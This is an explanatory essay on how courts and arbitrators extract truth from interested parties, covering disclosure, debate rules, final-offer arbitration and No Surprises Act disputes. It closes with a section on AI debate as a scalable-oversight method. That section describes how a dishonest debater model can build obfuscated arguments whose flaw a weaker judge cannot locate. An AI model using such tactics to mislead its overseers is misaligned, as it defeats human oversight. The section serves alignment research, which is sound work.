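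Economists call this *unravelling*, and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) gave an early account of it. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) found that a judge who reasons this way may not need to hear from an opponent if she knows enough about the facts and the party's motives. Here she has to know that the report exists and that the builder wants a high award.

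Many people are not this sceptical. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News*, ran a simple game in which a sender could reveal private information to a receiver or withhold it. Senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about withheld information unless they got repeated feedback. How much senders withheld depended closely on how they expected receivers to act, and on average those expectations were accurate.

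A juror who hears only one case gets no such feedback. If the builder's judge always awards $2,000 for silence, she overpays by $2,000 when the grade is 0 and by $1,000 when it is 1. Across all cases, she overpays by an average of $600.

An opponent can correct the judge's error without making her any more sceptical. Suppose the homeowner also has a copy of the report. The builder shows it if the grade is above 2, and the homeowner shows it if the grade is below 2. If the grade is exactly 2, neither needs to, because $2,000 is the right award. The judge would reach the right award whatever figure she started from, because whenever her figure is wrong, one party gains by correcting it. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition between parties with sufficiently opposed interests can make up for a judge's lack of sophistication and prior knowledge.

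This argument holds only if somebody can verify the facts and each fact helps a party who knows it. If the builder and the homeowner had both ignored a permit rule, for example, neither would tell the court.

### When a party may have no evidence

Silence is harder to interpret if the builder may never have had a report. Suppose half of all builders have none, through no fault of their own, and the homeowner has no copy. If builders with a 0 or a 1 hide their reports, the average grade among everyone who stays silent is about 1.57. The judge therefore awards $1,571 for silence, which is enough to keep those builders silent but not builders with a 2 or more. A builder with a 0 gets $1,571 that he doesn't deserve, while one without a report gets $429 less than his work is worth on average. If 90% of builders had reports, the award for silence would fall to $714, and only those with a 0 would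 hide them.

*Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* likewise finds that uncertainty about what the sender knows rules out full truth-telling in equilibrium. With two parties, each may also lack some of the evidence. In *Debates and Decisions*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2001) describe a 1994 model by Hyun Song Shin in which each party may have proof that the right payment is above or below certain figures. In equilibrium, each party shows only the proof that helps its own side.

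The judge can learn something even when neither party proves anything, if she knows which party was more likely to have proof. Suppose a claim is equally likely to be true or false. A claimant with a true claim can prove it 80% of the time, while a defendant facing a false claim can disprove it only 40% of the time. If neither offers proof, the claim is false with probability 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2), or 75%. The judge should therefore reject it, which puts the burden of proof on the claimant. She makes a mistake only when a true claim lacks proof, which happens in 10% of all cases.

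By comparison, an investigator working alone who finds the answer 60% of the time, the average of the two parties' chances, has to guess in the other 40% of cases, so she is wrong in 20%. *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (Shin, 1998) shows that an *adversarial* procedure, in which the parties make their cases, does strictly better than an *inquisitorial* one, in which the arbitrator investigates. This holds even if the arbitrator is, on average, as well informed as the parties. The advantage comes from placing the burden of proof effectively.

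Block and Parker (2000), in *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making*, found that participants did not draw this inference when the decisive facts were not revealed. Those in the adversarial procedure were also more inclined to divide the money equally, which in the example would ignore what the judge can learn from the claimant's silence. Shin's result therefore depends on a judge who reasons better than these participants did, or on a rule that specifies what she should infer.

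### Claims that are hard to prove

The parties may be able to disprove false claims even if they can't prove true ones. Suppose the builder and the homeowner both know the grade, but nobody has the report. The builder names a grade. The homeowner has photographs that would disprove any exaggeration but don't show the true grade. The builder does best to tell the truth if the judge believes his claim unless the homeowner disproves it, and awards him nothing if it is disproved.

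According to Glazer and Rubinstein, Lipman and Seppi (1995) argued that a little provability is enough for an equilibrium in which the judge believes one party unless the other refutes the claim. The other party must be able to refute the lies that would benefit the first, and the penalty for being caught lying must be severe.

Without the photographs, the builder would claim a 4 and the homeowner a 0, whatever the true grade. Economists use the term *cheap talk* for unverifiable statements that a speaker can make without expense or penalty. In a 1982 paper, Crawford and Sobel showed that such statements become more informative as the interests of speaker and listener become more alike.

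A standard version of their model shows how much information an interested expert can convey. A client wants to spend exactly what a project needs, which is equally likely to be any amount from $0 to $100,000. Her architect knows the figure but would like her to spend $10,000 more. He can't credibly name an exact amount, because he would inflate it. But he can credibly say whether the project needs more than $30,000. She will then spend the average for the range he indicates, which is $65,000 if the need is above $30,000 and $15,000 if it is below. The cutoff is $30,000 because, if the project needs exactly that, he would like her to spend $40,000, which is midway between $15,000 and $65,000, so both answers are equally bad for him. If he wanted her to overspend by $25,000 or more, nothing he said could be informative.

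Opposing parties in a lawsuit have much less in common than that, so the theory suggests that a judge should ignore their unverifiable claims. Boudreau and McCubbins (2008) tested this in *Nothing But the Truth*, using two-choice mathematics problems from the SAT, an American university admissions test. Participants acting as jurors had 60 seconds to answer each problem, and they won 50 cents if they were right and lost 50 cents if they were wrong. Before they answered, two other participants who had seen the correct answer each told them "a" or "b". One of these experts gained when jurors were right and the other gained when they were wrong, but the jurors did not know which was which.

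The jurors did better than people who answered alone. The improvement came from problems where both experts told the truth, because jurors tended to trust answers the experts agreed on. Trusting agreement worked only because experts with a reason to lie did not always lie. Experts who had more to gain, or who had learned how jurors were deciding, might have lied more often.

Penalties for lying and the threat of verification often made the experts more truthful and the jurors more accurate. Within the range that Boudreau and McCubbins tried, small penalties could work as well as large ones. In another version, the experts could exchange reasons. The experts were no more truthful, and jurors always heard conflicting answers, but the jurors did better than when they heard answers without reasons. A plausible explanation is that jurors could check some of the mathematical reasoning themselves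 instead of relying only on the experts' word.

People may ignore even free information if listening takes too much effort. Boudreau and McCubbins cite an experiment by McCubbins and Rodriguez in which 97% of participants chose to hear from others when it was free. A small charge cut this to 50%, and a larger one to 4%.

### A judge with time for two arguments

Glazer and Rubinstein ask how a judge should run a dispute when she can hear only two arguments. In their model, five points decide the case, and each favours either the claimant or the defendant. The party favoured by at least three points should win. Each party knows all five points but can raise only those that actually favour it. Glazer and Rubinstein count how many of the 32 possible cases end in the wrong verdict under each procedure.

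Suppose only the claimant speaks, and he wins if he can show any two points. He then wins wrongly in all ten cases where he has exactly two. The judge can do better by requiring both points to come from the same group, either 1, 2 and 3 or 4 and 5. Any three points include two from the same group, so a claimant who deserves to win always can. He then wins wrongly in only four cases, when he has exactly 1 and 2, 1 and 3, 2 and 3, or 4 and 5.

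If both parties speak at the same time and raise one point each, the best rule results in the equivalent of five wrong verdicts. Under one such rule, the points are arranged in a circle, and the defendant wins if his point is next to the claimant's. In ten cases neither side has a point that is sure to win, so each wins half the time, which accounts for the five wrong verdicts.

The best procedure lets the claimant raise one point and the defendant reply with one, under a rule such as this:

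| The claimant raises | The defendant wins by replying with |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 or 5 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 or 5 |
| 5 | 1 or 4 |

A claimant with points 1, 4 and 5 can raise 5, and the defendant has no winning reply. The rule gives only three wrong verdicts. A claimant with only 1 and 2 wrongly wins by raising 1, because the defendant can't reply with 2. A claimant with only 3 and 4 wins in the same way. A claimant with 1, 3 and 5 deserves to win but loses, because the defendant can answer each of them with 2 or 4.

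Under this rule, the judge can also learn from a reply which better replies the defendant didn't have. If the judge only counted points, every exchange would be a tie. Suppose the claimant raises point 1 and the defendant answers with point 3. The judge can infer that point 2 favours the claimant, since the defendant would otherwise have used it. The claimant then has two points to the defendant's one and needs only one of the remaining two, so there is a 75% chance that he deserves to win.

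If the defendant answers with 2 instead, the judge also learns something from the claimant's choice of point. The claimant would have raised a point the defendant couldn't answer if he had one, which rules out three of the eight ways the other points could fall. He has a majority in only one of the remaining five, so his chance of deserving to win is 20%.

This makes a reply's strength depend on which point it answers. Points 1 and 3 each fail as a reply to the other, although all five points carry equal weight.

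Glazer and Rubinstein found signs that people judge replies this way. They asked students in Tel Aviv to imagine arguing that education had improved in most capital cities, after an opponent had shown that it had got worse in Bangkok. They could reply with good news from Manila, Mexico City, Cairo or Brussels. Half of the 38 students given the Bangkok example chose Manila. Among 62 other students, whose opponent used Amsterdam instead, 78% chose Brussels.

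Students may have thought that neighbouring cities have similar schools, so another question ruled out that explanation. In this question, an opponent had quoted an expert who preferred one television channel's programmes on Tuesday. The students could reply with the same expert's opposite verdict for either Wednesday or Thursday. Of 58 students, 69% thought Wednesday was the stronger reply. Glazer and Rubinstein suggest that skipping the nearest example sounds like an admission that it favours the other side. The students chose replies and didn't judge the debate, so the survey doesn't show that judges who think this way reach better decisions.

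The three-error rule is also too arbitrary for most people to remember. If the judge could only divide the five cities into "Far East" and "not Far East", the best rule for a reply would require a city from the same group, which would give seven wrong verdicts. The judge would reach only four wrong verdicts by letting one party speak alone and show two cities from the same group. An opponent's reply therefore helps only if the judge knows how to interpret it.

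These rules all limit the parties to claims they can prove. Without that restriction, the claimant could name three points, and the defendant would win if he could show that one of them was in his favour. This procedure never gives a wrong verdict, and the judge has to examine only one piece of evidence. Proposals for debate between AI models divide the work in a similar way, with one model making a claim and the other looking for its weakest part.

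### Why two advocates may cost less than one investigator

The discussion so far has assumed that the parties already have all the evidence they will get, but often someone has to find it first. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) argue in *Advocates* that two partisans can be easier to motivate than one neutral investigator. Beniers, Dur and Swank (2003) set out this model and extend it in *Sequential Advocacy*.

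An official has to choose between policy A, policy B and leaving things as they are. He adopts a policy if he sees evidence for it and none for the other, and otherwise changes nothing. He can't tell how hard anyone has searched for evidence, and he can't write a contract that depends on that evidence, so he has to pay the people who search according to the decision.

Suppose evidence for each policy exists with probability 60%, and a search finds existing evidence half the time. A search then succeeds with probability x = 0.3. Suppose also that each search costs the advocate K = $100. If the official hires one advocate for each policy, each wins when her own search succeeds and the other's fails, which happens with probability 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. A reward of $476 for winning makes her search worthwhile. The official then pays each advocate $100 on average, or $200 in total.

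A single investigator has to make both searches. If the official pays her whenever he adopts either policy, she earns the reward with probability 0.3 after one search and 0.42 after two. The second search adds only 0.12 because it may turn up evidence that cancels what the first one found. The reward therefore has to be at least $100/0.12, or about $833, for her to make both searches, and she then earns $350 on average. Paying her even when nothing changes would not help, because she could collect that money without searching.

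In general, an advocate's reward must be K/[x(1 − x)] and the investigator's K/[x(1 − 2x)]. The investigator's reward grows without limit as x approaches one half, and when x is above one half, no reward based on the decision will make her do both searches. A conscientious investigator who would do both for a salary of $200 would cost the same as the two advocates, so the argument for advocates holds only if investigators need incentives to work.

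In *Partisan Advocates*, Kim (2014) lets agents' pay depend on the information they provide as well as on the decision, and still finds that partisan agents cost less to hire than impartial ones.

Beniers and colleagues show that advocates become more expensive if they can search twice. Once one finds evidence, the other can no longer win outright, so she will keep looking only if the official rewards her for preventing a change. But she might collect that reward without working, so the reward for winning has to rise as well. In the example, each advocate would receive about $467 on average for $170 of effort.

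The official can avoid this extra cost by hiring the advocates one after the other and setting the second one's reward after learning what the first has found. Beniers and colleagues compare this to European budgets, in which spending ministries first argue for more money and the finance ministry then looks for cuts. But this process takes longer or allows less searching.

### What advocates hide and what they spend

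Beniers and colleagues assume that nobody can conceal evidence. Without that assumption, a neutral investigator who finds evidence for both policies gets $833 if she hides half of it and nothing if she presents it all. Advocates also have a reason to hide evidence, but each has an opponent who is looking for what she would hide. In the example, though, a search misses existing evidence half the time, so an opponent is not a reliable safeguard.

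Fluet and Lanzi, in *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, find that cross-examination makes verdicts worse unless there are suitable safeguards. It lets one side try to show that the other is withholding something, but a court could become suspicious of a party who has withheld nothing.

Parties who do disclose will choose their most extreme evidence. In *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, Kobayashi and Froeb (2000) compare a court that relies on each side's most favourable evidence with an ideal investigator who averages a neutral sample, and find that neither is always better.

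Suppose ten experts estimate the cost of a repair, each equally likely to be off by any amount up to $1,000 in either direction. The midpoint between the highest and lowest estimates has a typical error of about $123, compared with $183 for the average of all ten. But one wildly wrong estimate distorts the midpoint more than the average. If the true cost is $10,000 and five estimates are $8,000, $9,000, $10,000, $11,000 and $22,000, the average is $12,000 and the midpoint is $15,000.

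Opponents may also spend money cancelling out each other's efforts. In an experiment, Guerra, Massenot and colleagues (2022) compared how the adversarial and inquisitorial systems affected how much care people took to avoid harm, whether they settled, and what they spent on litigation. The inquisitorial system led to less spending and tended to strengthen deterrence, but fewer cases settled. One likely reason is that each side saves less by settling when trials are cheaper.

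Losing parties may also be slower to accept an adversarial verdict. Sevier (2014), in *The Truth-Justice Tradeoff*, found that litigants' views of how much truth and justice the system had produced depended heavily on the outcome under the adversarial system, but not under the inquisitorial system.

The hardest objection to answer is that parties may have very unequal resources. *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting* (Demougin and Deffains, 2008) finds that the adversarial procedure always achieves a given level of justice at a lower social cost. But the inquisitorial procedure may be better overall, because it lets the state decide how much to spend on investigation, whereas adversarial spending depends mainly on what each person can afford. Unequal resources also weaken the sceptical inference. A builder who couldn't pay an engineer has no report to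 show, and a judge who assumes the worst will treat his work as if it had scored 0.

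## What does final-offer arbitration do to the parties' claims?

Suppose a baseball player and his club can't settle on his salary, but have agreed in advance to accept an arbitrator's decision. In *conventional arbitration*, the arbitrator hears both sides and awards whatever she thinks is fair. The usual worry is that she will split the difference. If the club offered $900,000 and the player asked for $1.1 million, he would get $1 million. If he asked for $1.5 million, he would get $1.2 million. Each extra dollar he asks for would raise his award by 50 cents, so he has a reason to ask for too much, and the club has the same reason to offer too little.

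The economist Carl Stevens proposed final-offer arbitration in 1966, according to *An Analysis of Dual-Issue Final-Offer Arbitration* (2015). The arbitrator must choose one of the two parties' offers unchanged, which gives each party a reason to make a moderate offer.

### How far apart the offers end up

Farber (1980), in *An Analysis of Final-Offer Arbitration*, and Brams and Merrill (1983), in *Equilibrium Strategies for Final-Offer Arbitration*, worked out how moderate the parties' offers would be. In the basic model, the arbitrator has a fair award in mind and picks whichever offer is closer to it. The parties don't know what that award is, but they agree on how likely each value is, and each cares only about the average award.

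Let the club offer a and the player ask for b. The club wins if x is below the midpoint, m = (a + b)/2. Write F(m) for the probability of that. The average award is

a × F(m) + b × [1 − F(m)].

If the player asks for one dollar more, he gains a dollar whenever he wins, which is worth 1 − F(m) on average. But the midpoint rises by 50 cents, so he wins slightly less often, and each lost case costs him b − a. If f(m) is the probability density of x at the midpoint, this costs him (b − a) × f(m)/2 on average. He should raise his demand until the gain equals the cost:

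1 − F(m) = (b − a) × f(m)/2.

The club lowers its offer until

F(m) = (b − a) × f(m)/2.

The right-hand sides are the same, so F(m) must be one half. Trainor, in *Final-Offer Arbitration*, points out what this means: the midpoint of the offers is the median of the arbitrator's possible awards. Putting one half back into either equation gives b − a = 1/f(m). For a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the density at the median is 1/(σ√(2π)), so

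b − a = σ√(2π) ≈ 2.51σ.

Suppose the median is $1 million and σ is $100,000. In equilibrium, the club offers about $875,000 and the player asks for about $1,125,000, a gap of about $251,000. If the player asked for $1 million instead, he would win 73% of the time rather than half, but his average award would fall by about $33,000. If he asked for about $1,225,000, he would win 31% of the time and his average award would fall by about $17,000.

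The rule limits exaggeration but does not produce honest claims. These two parties agree about what an arbitrator is likely to think fair, yet they still submit offers a quarter of a million dollars apart. The gap depends on how unpredictable the arbitrator is. If the parties thought the arbitrator equally likely to consider any award between $900,000 and $1.1 million fair, the formula would put their offers at the two ends of that range.

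The awards also become less accurate. In the example, the arbitrator's own figure lies between the two offers 79% of the time, and she then has to award something more extreme than she thinks right. Her award differs from her own figure by about $66,000 on average, whereas a conventional arbitrator who ignored the offers would award exactly her own figure. *Conventional versus Final-Offer Arbitration* (Fluet and Gabuthy, 2014) found a similar trade-off in a model where the parties know the facts and spend money to mislead a sophisticated arbitrator. The parties spend less under final-offer arbitration, but the decisions contain larger errors.

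Real parties may not fit the basic model. Farber showed that the more cautious party makes a more reasonable offer and wins more often, but also gets worse terms if the two sides settle. By contrast, according to *An Analysis of Dual-Issue Final-Offer Arbitration*, Dickinson (2006) found that optimistic parties, who expect the arbitrator to favour them, make offers that are further apart.

### Rules meant to close the gap

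In *Binding Versus Final-Offer Arbitration* (1986), Brams and Merrill proposed *combined arbitration*. If the arbitrator's figure falls between the two offers, she must pick the closer offer, as in final-offer arbitration. If it falls outside them, she awards her own figure. If the offers meet or cross, the final-offer rule applies.

This rule reduces the reward for a high demand. When the arbitrator's figure is above what the player asked for, he gets her figure, so asking for more would gain him nothing. At offers of $875,000 and $1,125,000, asking for another dollar gains him only 39 cents on average and still costs him 50 cents. He therefore does better to lower his demand, and the club does better to raise its offer. The same is true at every narrower gap, so the offers meet at the median.

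But the incentive to move towards the middle weakens as the offers approach each other. Once they are $100,000 apart, the player gains less than a cent for each dollar he concedes, which may not be enough to move a stubborn negotiator. Brams and Merrill's proof also requires that the distribution of possible awards has a single peak and is symmetric about its median. If the offers do meet, the award is the parties' shared forecast of what a typical arbitrator would award, and the actual arbitrator's view of the case doesn't affect it.

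Armstrong (2004) describes another variant, which Zeng proposed in 2003 using ideas from second-price auctions, where the winner pays the runner-up's bid. A party's offer affects whether it wins, but the size of the award depends on how far the other side's offer was from the arbitrator's figure. A party therefore can't increase its winnings by exaggerating its demand.

*Response to "Equilibrium Strategies for Final-Offer Arbitration"*, a reply to Brams and Merrill's 1983 paper, argued instead that the ordinary rule works very well under another model of the arbitrator, so arbitrators may be able to bring the parties' offers closer together by how they conduct a case.

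### Whether the original worry was right

An extravagant demand gains less in conventional arbitration than the midpoint example suggests, because arbitrators consider the facts of the case rather than simply splitting the difference. *The General Basis of Arbitrator Behavior* (Farber and Bazerman, 1984) collected practising arbitrators' decisions in 25 hypothetical cases under both conventional and final-offer rules. The arbitrators seemed to have much the same idea of an appropriate award under either rule. *Arbitrator Decision Making* (Bazerman and Farber) found that the offers did influence conventional awards, but that arbitrators gave the offers less weight and the facts more when the offers were far apart.

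Final-offer arbitration could still be useful if it led more people to settle. Ashenfelter, Currie, Farber and Spiegel tested this in a 1992 experiment in which participants bargained for money under different rules. Disputes were at least as common under final-offer arbitration as under conventional arbitration with the same distribution of fair awards. Disputes were rarer when conventional awards were less predictable, and much rarer when participants who failed to agree lost all the money. The expense or risk of a dispute seems to have mattered more than the choice between the two rules.

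In real labour negotiations, by contrast, settlement has been more common under final-offer arbitration. Bazerman and Farber calculated the range of deals that both sides would prefer to arbitration if they had the same expectations. The range was wider under conventional arbitration, which ought to make settlement easier there. They concluded that differing expectations can't fully explain why negotiations fail. The places that adopted each rule may also have differed in other ways, which is a reason to trust the experiment more on the effect of the rule itself.

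Baseball is the best-known example of the final-offer rule. Most players settle before a hearing, so the cases arbitrators decide are an unusual sample. In 2024 Vladimir Guerrero Jr. asked the Toronto Blue Jays for $19.9 million, the club offered $18.05 million, and the arbitrators chose his figure. If both sides had followed the basic model, the $1.85 million gap would imply a σ of about $740,000. But nobody can observe σ separately, so a gap like this can't confirm the formula.

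*Convergence or Divergence in Final-Offer Arbitration in Professional Baseball* (Coleman, Jennings and McLaughlin, 1993) contrasts practitioners' belief that the rule encourages agreement with theorists' finding that the offers don't converge. Both may be right, since a player and a club can submit offers that are far apart and still settle because neither wants to risk losing.

### Millions of medical bills

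The largest recent test is in American health care. The No Surprises Act, which Congress passed in 2020, protects privately insured patients from many bills by doctors and hospitals outside their insurer's network. The provider and insurer must settle the price between themselves. If they can't agree after 30 business days of negotiation, either can take the dispute to a government-certified private arbitrator, which must choose one side's offer. One factor it considers is the *qualifying payment amount* (QPA), roughly the insurer's median in-network rate for the same service.

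Federal agencies expected about 22,000 disputes a year. Providers and insurers filed 1,372,563 in the second half of 2025 alone, according to the *Supplemental Background on Federal Independent Dispute Resolution Public Use Files* from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare. Arbitrators decided 1,145,039 disputes in those six months. Providers won 85% of them, and the winning offer exceeded the qualifying payment amount (QPA) in 87%. The providers' win rate was 81% in 2023, 85% in 2024 and 88% in early 2025, according to Georgetown CHIR's *The No Surprises Act IDR Process*.

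In the basic model each side wins half the time, but providers won 85% of decisions. Defaults, in which only one side submitted an offer and paid its fees, explain little of this difference, because they made up only 17% of decisions and providers won 84% of the others.

A likelier explanation is that insurers offer too little to win. Hoadley and Watts, in *Spending On IDR Process Pushes No Surprises Act Costs*, found that the median winning offer in 2025 was 105% of the QPA for insurers and 445% for providers. An insurer that wins 14% of its cases pays its own offer only in those cases, so adding a dollar to every offer would cost it 14 cents per case on average, and it would win more often. CMS notes that providers often base their offers on what the same insurer has paid before. An insurer may therefore keep its offers low because a generous one could raise prices in many later cases.

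That also undermines the restraint the model predicts for providers. The player in the example stops at $1,125,000 because the range of likely awards is fixed. If past awards become evidence in later cases, a high award can raise the whole range. Hoadley and Watts see no sign of a ceiling so far. The top tenth of provider awards were at least 1,226% of the QPA in 2024 and at least 1,771% in 2025.

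Providers allege that insurers' QPAs are sometimes artificially low, even below Medicare rates, and that this drives providers to arbitration, according to the American College of Radiology's summary of a 2026 federal rule (ACR (2026)). If so, 445% overstates how far the awards exceed a fair price. But QPAs that were always too low by the same proportion would not explain why the median award to surgeons rose from 712% of the QPA in 2023 to 1,355% in 2025. A change in which operations reached arbitration might explain part of the rise.

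Hoadley and Watts estimate that the system cost $22.4 billion from 2022 to 2025, of which $15.6 billion was awards above the QPA and the rest was fees and paperwork. Doubling the QPA benchmark would lower their $16.6 billion estimate for 2025 by only about $2.3 billion. Specialty providers dispute these Georgetown estimates, according to Healthcare Dive's *Surprise Billing*. *No Surprises Act Arbitration Added $8.39B in 2025 Plan Obligations* (Atta, 2026) describes a separate estimate by the Employee Benefit Research Institute that covers only employers' plans.

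### Who pays the fees, and which cases they bring

For each dispute, both sides pay the government a nonrefundable administrative fee. Both also pay the arbitrator's fee when they submit their offers, but the winner gets that fee back, so only the loser ends up paying the arbitrator. In 2026 arbitrators charged between $425 and $800 for a single dispute, and up to $1,125 for a batch of up to 25 items.

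The administrative fee rose from $50 to $115 under a rule that the American Hospital Association (AHA, 2023) summarised, then fell to $15 in June 2026. The law ties the fee to the government's costs. ACR explains that officials divided expected spending of $119.4 million by an expected 6.9 million payments. That gives about $17, and they settled on $15. The more disputes people file, the lower the fee can go, which makes filing more attractive.

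To see how much this matters, let G be the difference between the provider's offer and the insurer's. If the provider wins with probability p, filing is worthwhile when

p × G > administrative fee + (1 − p) × arbitrator's fee.

With an arbitrator's fee of $600, these are the smallest differences worth disputing, leaving out the cost of preparing the case:

| Provider's chance of winning | Administrative fee of $115 | Administrative fee of $15 |
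|---|---|---|
| 50% | $830 | $630 |
| 85% | $241 | $124 |

A provider that wins 85% of the time pays only $90 on average under the loser-pays fee, so the fee deters very little. The administrative fee is the larger obstacle to small claims, and cutting it halves the smallest difference worth arbitrating. Batching lowers that threshold further. If 25 similar items share a fee of $1,125 and are all won or lost together, a difference of about $9 per item is enough.

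The same fees give insurers a strong reason to give in. An insurer that expects to lose 85% of the time would pay an average of $525 in fees if it fights. Considering one case alone, it would save money by accepting any demand less than $3,500 above its own offer. Insurers that handle thousands of cases may fight anyway, since a reputation for giving in would invite more demands.

Providers defend the lower fee because it keeps arbitration accessible. The College of American Pathologists argued in *Federal IDR Process Administrative Fee Final Rule Released* that any increase in a non-refundable fee could shut doctors out completely, especially those with small claims. The government agrees that affordable access matters, and CMS's *Federal Independent Dispute Resolution Operations Final Rule* (2026) set the same $15 fee for every dispute, whatever the amount and whether or not the dispute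 turns out to be eligible.

*Five Problems With No Surprises Act Arbitration and How to Fix Them* (Duffy and White, 2026) reports that officials expect the fee cut to increase disputes by about 30%, but also expect other changes to reduce ineligible filings by half or more. The paper suggests that Congress allow higher or tiered fees. A fee that rose with the amount in dispute would discourage speculative claims for large sums without blocking a dispute over a pathologist's $80 bill. But fees only partly explain the number of disputes. Filings reached 1.75 million in the first half of 2026, about 50% more than a year before, and the $115 fee applied for nearly all of that time.

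### An arbitrator who earns a fee for each case

Arbitrators reportedly spend 50% to 80% of their time checking eligibility but earn nothing on a dispute they find ineligible, so they gain by letting doubtful cases through. Insurers challenged 42% of disputes in late 2025, and arbitrators threw out 19%. Physician groups put some of the blame on insurers, complaining in an April 2026 letter that insurers have the information needed to judge eligibility and fail to provide it (Indiana State Medical Association [ISMA], 2026).

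The loser pays the same fee whoever wins, so an arbitrator gains nothing directly from favouring either side. But the party that files the dispute, nearly always a provider, gets first choice of arbitrator, so a firm that rules for providers can expect more work. Labour arbitrators have less reason to favour one side, because they need a reputation for fairness with both unions and employers, as ADR Times' *Final Offer Arbitration* points out. Kleros also pays its jurors by the case, but draws them at random.

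The figures fit this suspicion. Hoadley and Watts compared the firms in the last quarter of 2025. Island Peer Review Organization ruled for providers in 99.4% of its cases, with a median award of 601% of the QPA. Medical Evaluators of Texas ruled for them in 54.5%, with a median of 159%. The firms most favourable to providers also received the most cases.

This doesn't prove that the firms slant their rulings to win business, because providers may choose a firm that already tends to agree with them, and those with the highest demands may choose most carefully. Either way, providers would gain from choosing the arbitrator. The best test would use disputes in which the government picked the firm at random, for instance after a conflict of interest. If the firms' rulings still differed widely on similar cases, the difference would have to come from the arbitrators rather than the mix of disputes.

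Regulators acted without waiting for such a test. In September 2026 Representative Frank Pallone asked six arbitration firms how they decide awards and earn their money (Pifer Parduhn, 2026, *Top Democrat investigates No Surprises arbiters*). In October, insurers' and employers' groups urged the government to stop approving arbitrators until it had stricter standards (Hughes, 2026, *Insurers, employers urge CMS to pause No Surprises arbiter recertifications*). On 4 November the government refused to recertify two of the 17 firms, including Island Peer Review Organization. Insurers welcomed the decision, and both firms said they could appeal (Pifer Parduhn, 2026, *CMS ousts 2 No Surprises arbiters as critics question impartiality*).

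Pallone has also introduced a bill to abolish the arbitration. CPR's *Feds Drop a Pair of No Surprises Arbitrators* explains that, from 2028, insurers would instead pay a set rate based on their own median in-network rates. That would end the exaggerated offers and the competition for providers' business. But every payment would then depend on a figure that providers already accuse insurers of understating, so somebody would have to audit the insurers' calculations.

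## Does debate between AI models help a weaker judge find the truth?

When an AI model's answers become too hard for its grader to check, training rewards a convincing wrong answer as much as a right one. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed helping the grader by having two models argue against each other, as opposing lawyers do before a judge.

In their game, two models see the same question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A judge reads the exchange and chooses the model that gave the most true, useful information. The game is *zero-sum*, meaning one model gains whatever the other loses.

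Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about where to go on holiday. One model answers Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one side has nothing to add that would change the judge's mind. The models argue only about the point that decides the question, so the judge never has to compare beaches or summer temperatures.

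Unlike lawyers, the models don't have to defend a side, and both may give the same answer. Developers would use debate mainly in training, and a model that has learned to give answers that survive a debate can later answer without one. This all depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues say only experiments can confirm for any particular setting.

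### Narrowing a dispute to one step

Irving and colleagues use prime numbers to show how a weak judge can settle a long argument. Suppose the judge can tell whether a small number is prime but has no time to count all the primes up to 64. There are 18, but one model, the *proposer*, says 19. It then has to divide its total between the numbers up to 32 and the rest, and it says 11 and 8. At least one of these counts must be wrong. The other model, the *critic*, picks the upper half, which really contains 7 primes, and the proposer has to divide its count again:

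| Numbers in dispute | Proposer's count of primes | True count |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 64 | 19 | 18 |
| 33 to 64 | 8 | 7 |
| 49 to 64 | 4 | 3 |
| 49 to 56 | 2 | 1 |
| 49 to 52 | 1 | 0 |
| 51 to 52 | 1 | 0 |
| 51 | 1 | 0 |

The proposer now has to claim that 51 is prime, and the judge can see that it is 3 × 17. She has checked six additions and one number. For a count of the primes up to a million, she would have to check about 20 additions. If the proposer had told the truth, every count would have been right, and the critic would have lost no matter which half it picked.

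A result from the theory of computation shows how much debate could help a weaker judge. The judge in this result is a *polynomial-time* program, whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. If one model can show the judge evidence, the judge can settle any question in the class NP, where a correct "yes" has a proof that is easy to check. With two opposing models and enough rounds, the judge can settle any question in PSPACE, which appears to be a much larger class. PSPACE covers every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is who should win a game of Go with a limited number of moves. An amateur can't work that out, but she can count the score after two perfect players have finished.

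The theorem assumes perfect debaters, which may need unlimited computing power, and a judge who follows her procedure without error. Irving and colleagues call the theorem an analogy and don't expect trained models to solve everything in PSPACE. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that any theory of how people could supervise models that solve such problems should centre on learning, though it calls it "tempting to say" that the theorem shows such supervision is possible.

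The judge may not need to read much. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) prove in *Debate is efficient with your time* that if a circuit of s logic gates can compute the answer, some debate exists in which the judge needs to inspect at most log(s) + 3 bits. For a circuit of about a million gates, the limit is 23 bits.

### Flaws that neither side can find

The critic wins the argument about primes because it can identify which half of the count is wrong. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano tested debate with human debaters and judges. They found that a dishonest debater can often build an argument whose fatal error is very hard to locate, which they call the *obfuscated arguments* problem.

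*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical example. A quick test shows that the product of two enormous primes isn't prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. A dishonest proposer says that the product is prime. It divides the possible values of the smaller factor into, say, ten ranges, and says that each contains no factor. The critic knows from the test that one of the ten statements is false, but not which one. If it guesses, the proposer divides the chosen range into ten again. After five rounds, the critic has a one in 100,000 chance of having chosen the range with the factor every time.

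A judge could settle this case by running the quick test herself. The problem is more serious when the models reach the answer through reasoning that people can't follow. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an argument short enough for an AI model to check may become far too long to write out once every step has to be simple enough for a person. The judge also can't reject every argument she can't follow to the end, because she would reject many honest ones too.

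*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proposes *doubly-efficient debate*, which removes the repeated splitting. The proposer must write out the whole argument in steps a person could judge, and the critic attacks one of them. The side with the correct answer then has the higher expected reward even if its computing power is limited. But the full argument may be very long. For a change to a large computer program, the proposer would have to explain in advance how and why every piece of the code works, whereas with repeated splitting it would explain only the piece the critic attacked.

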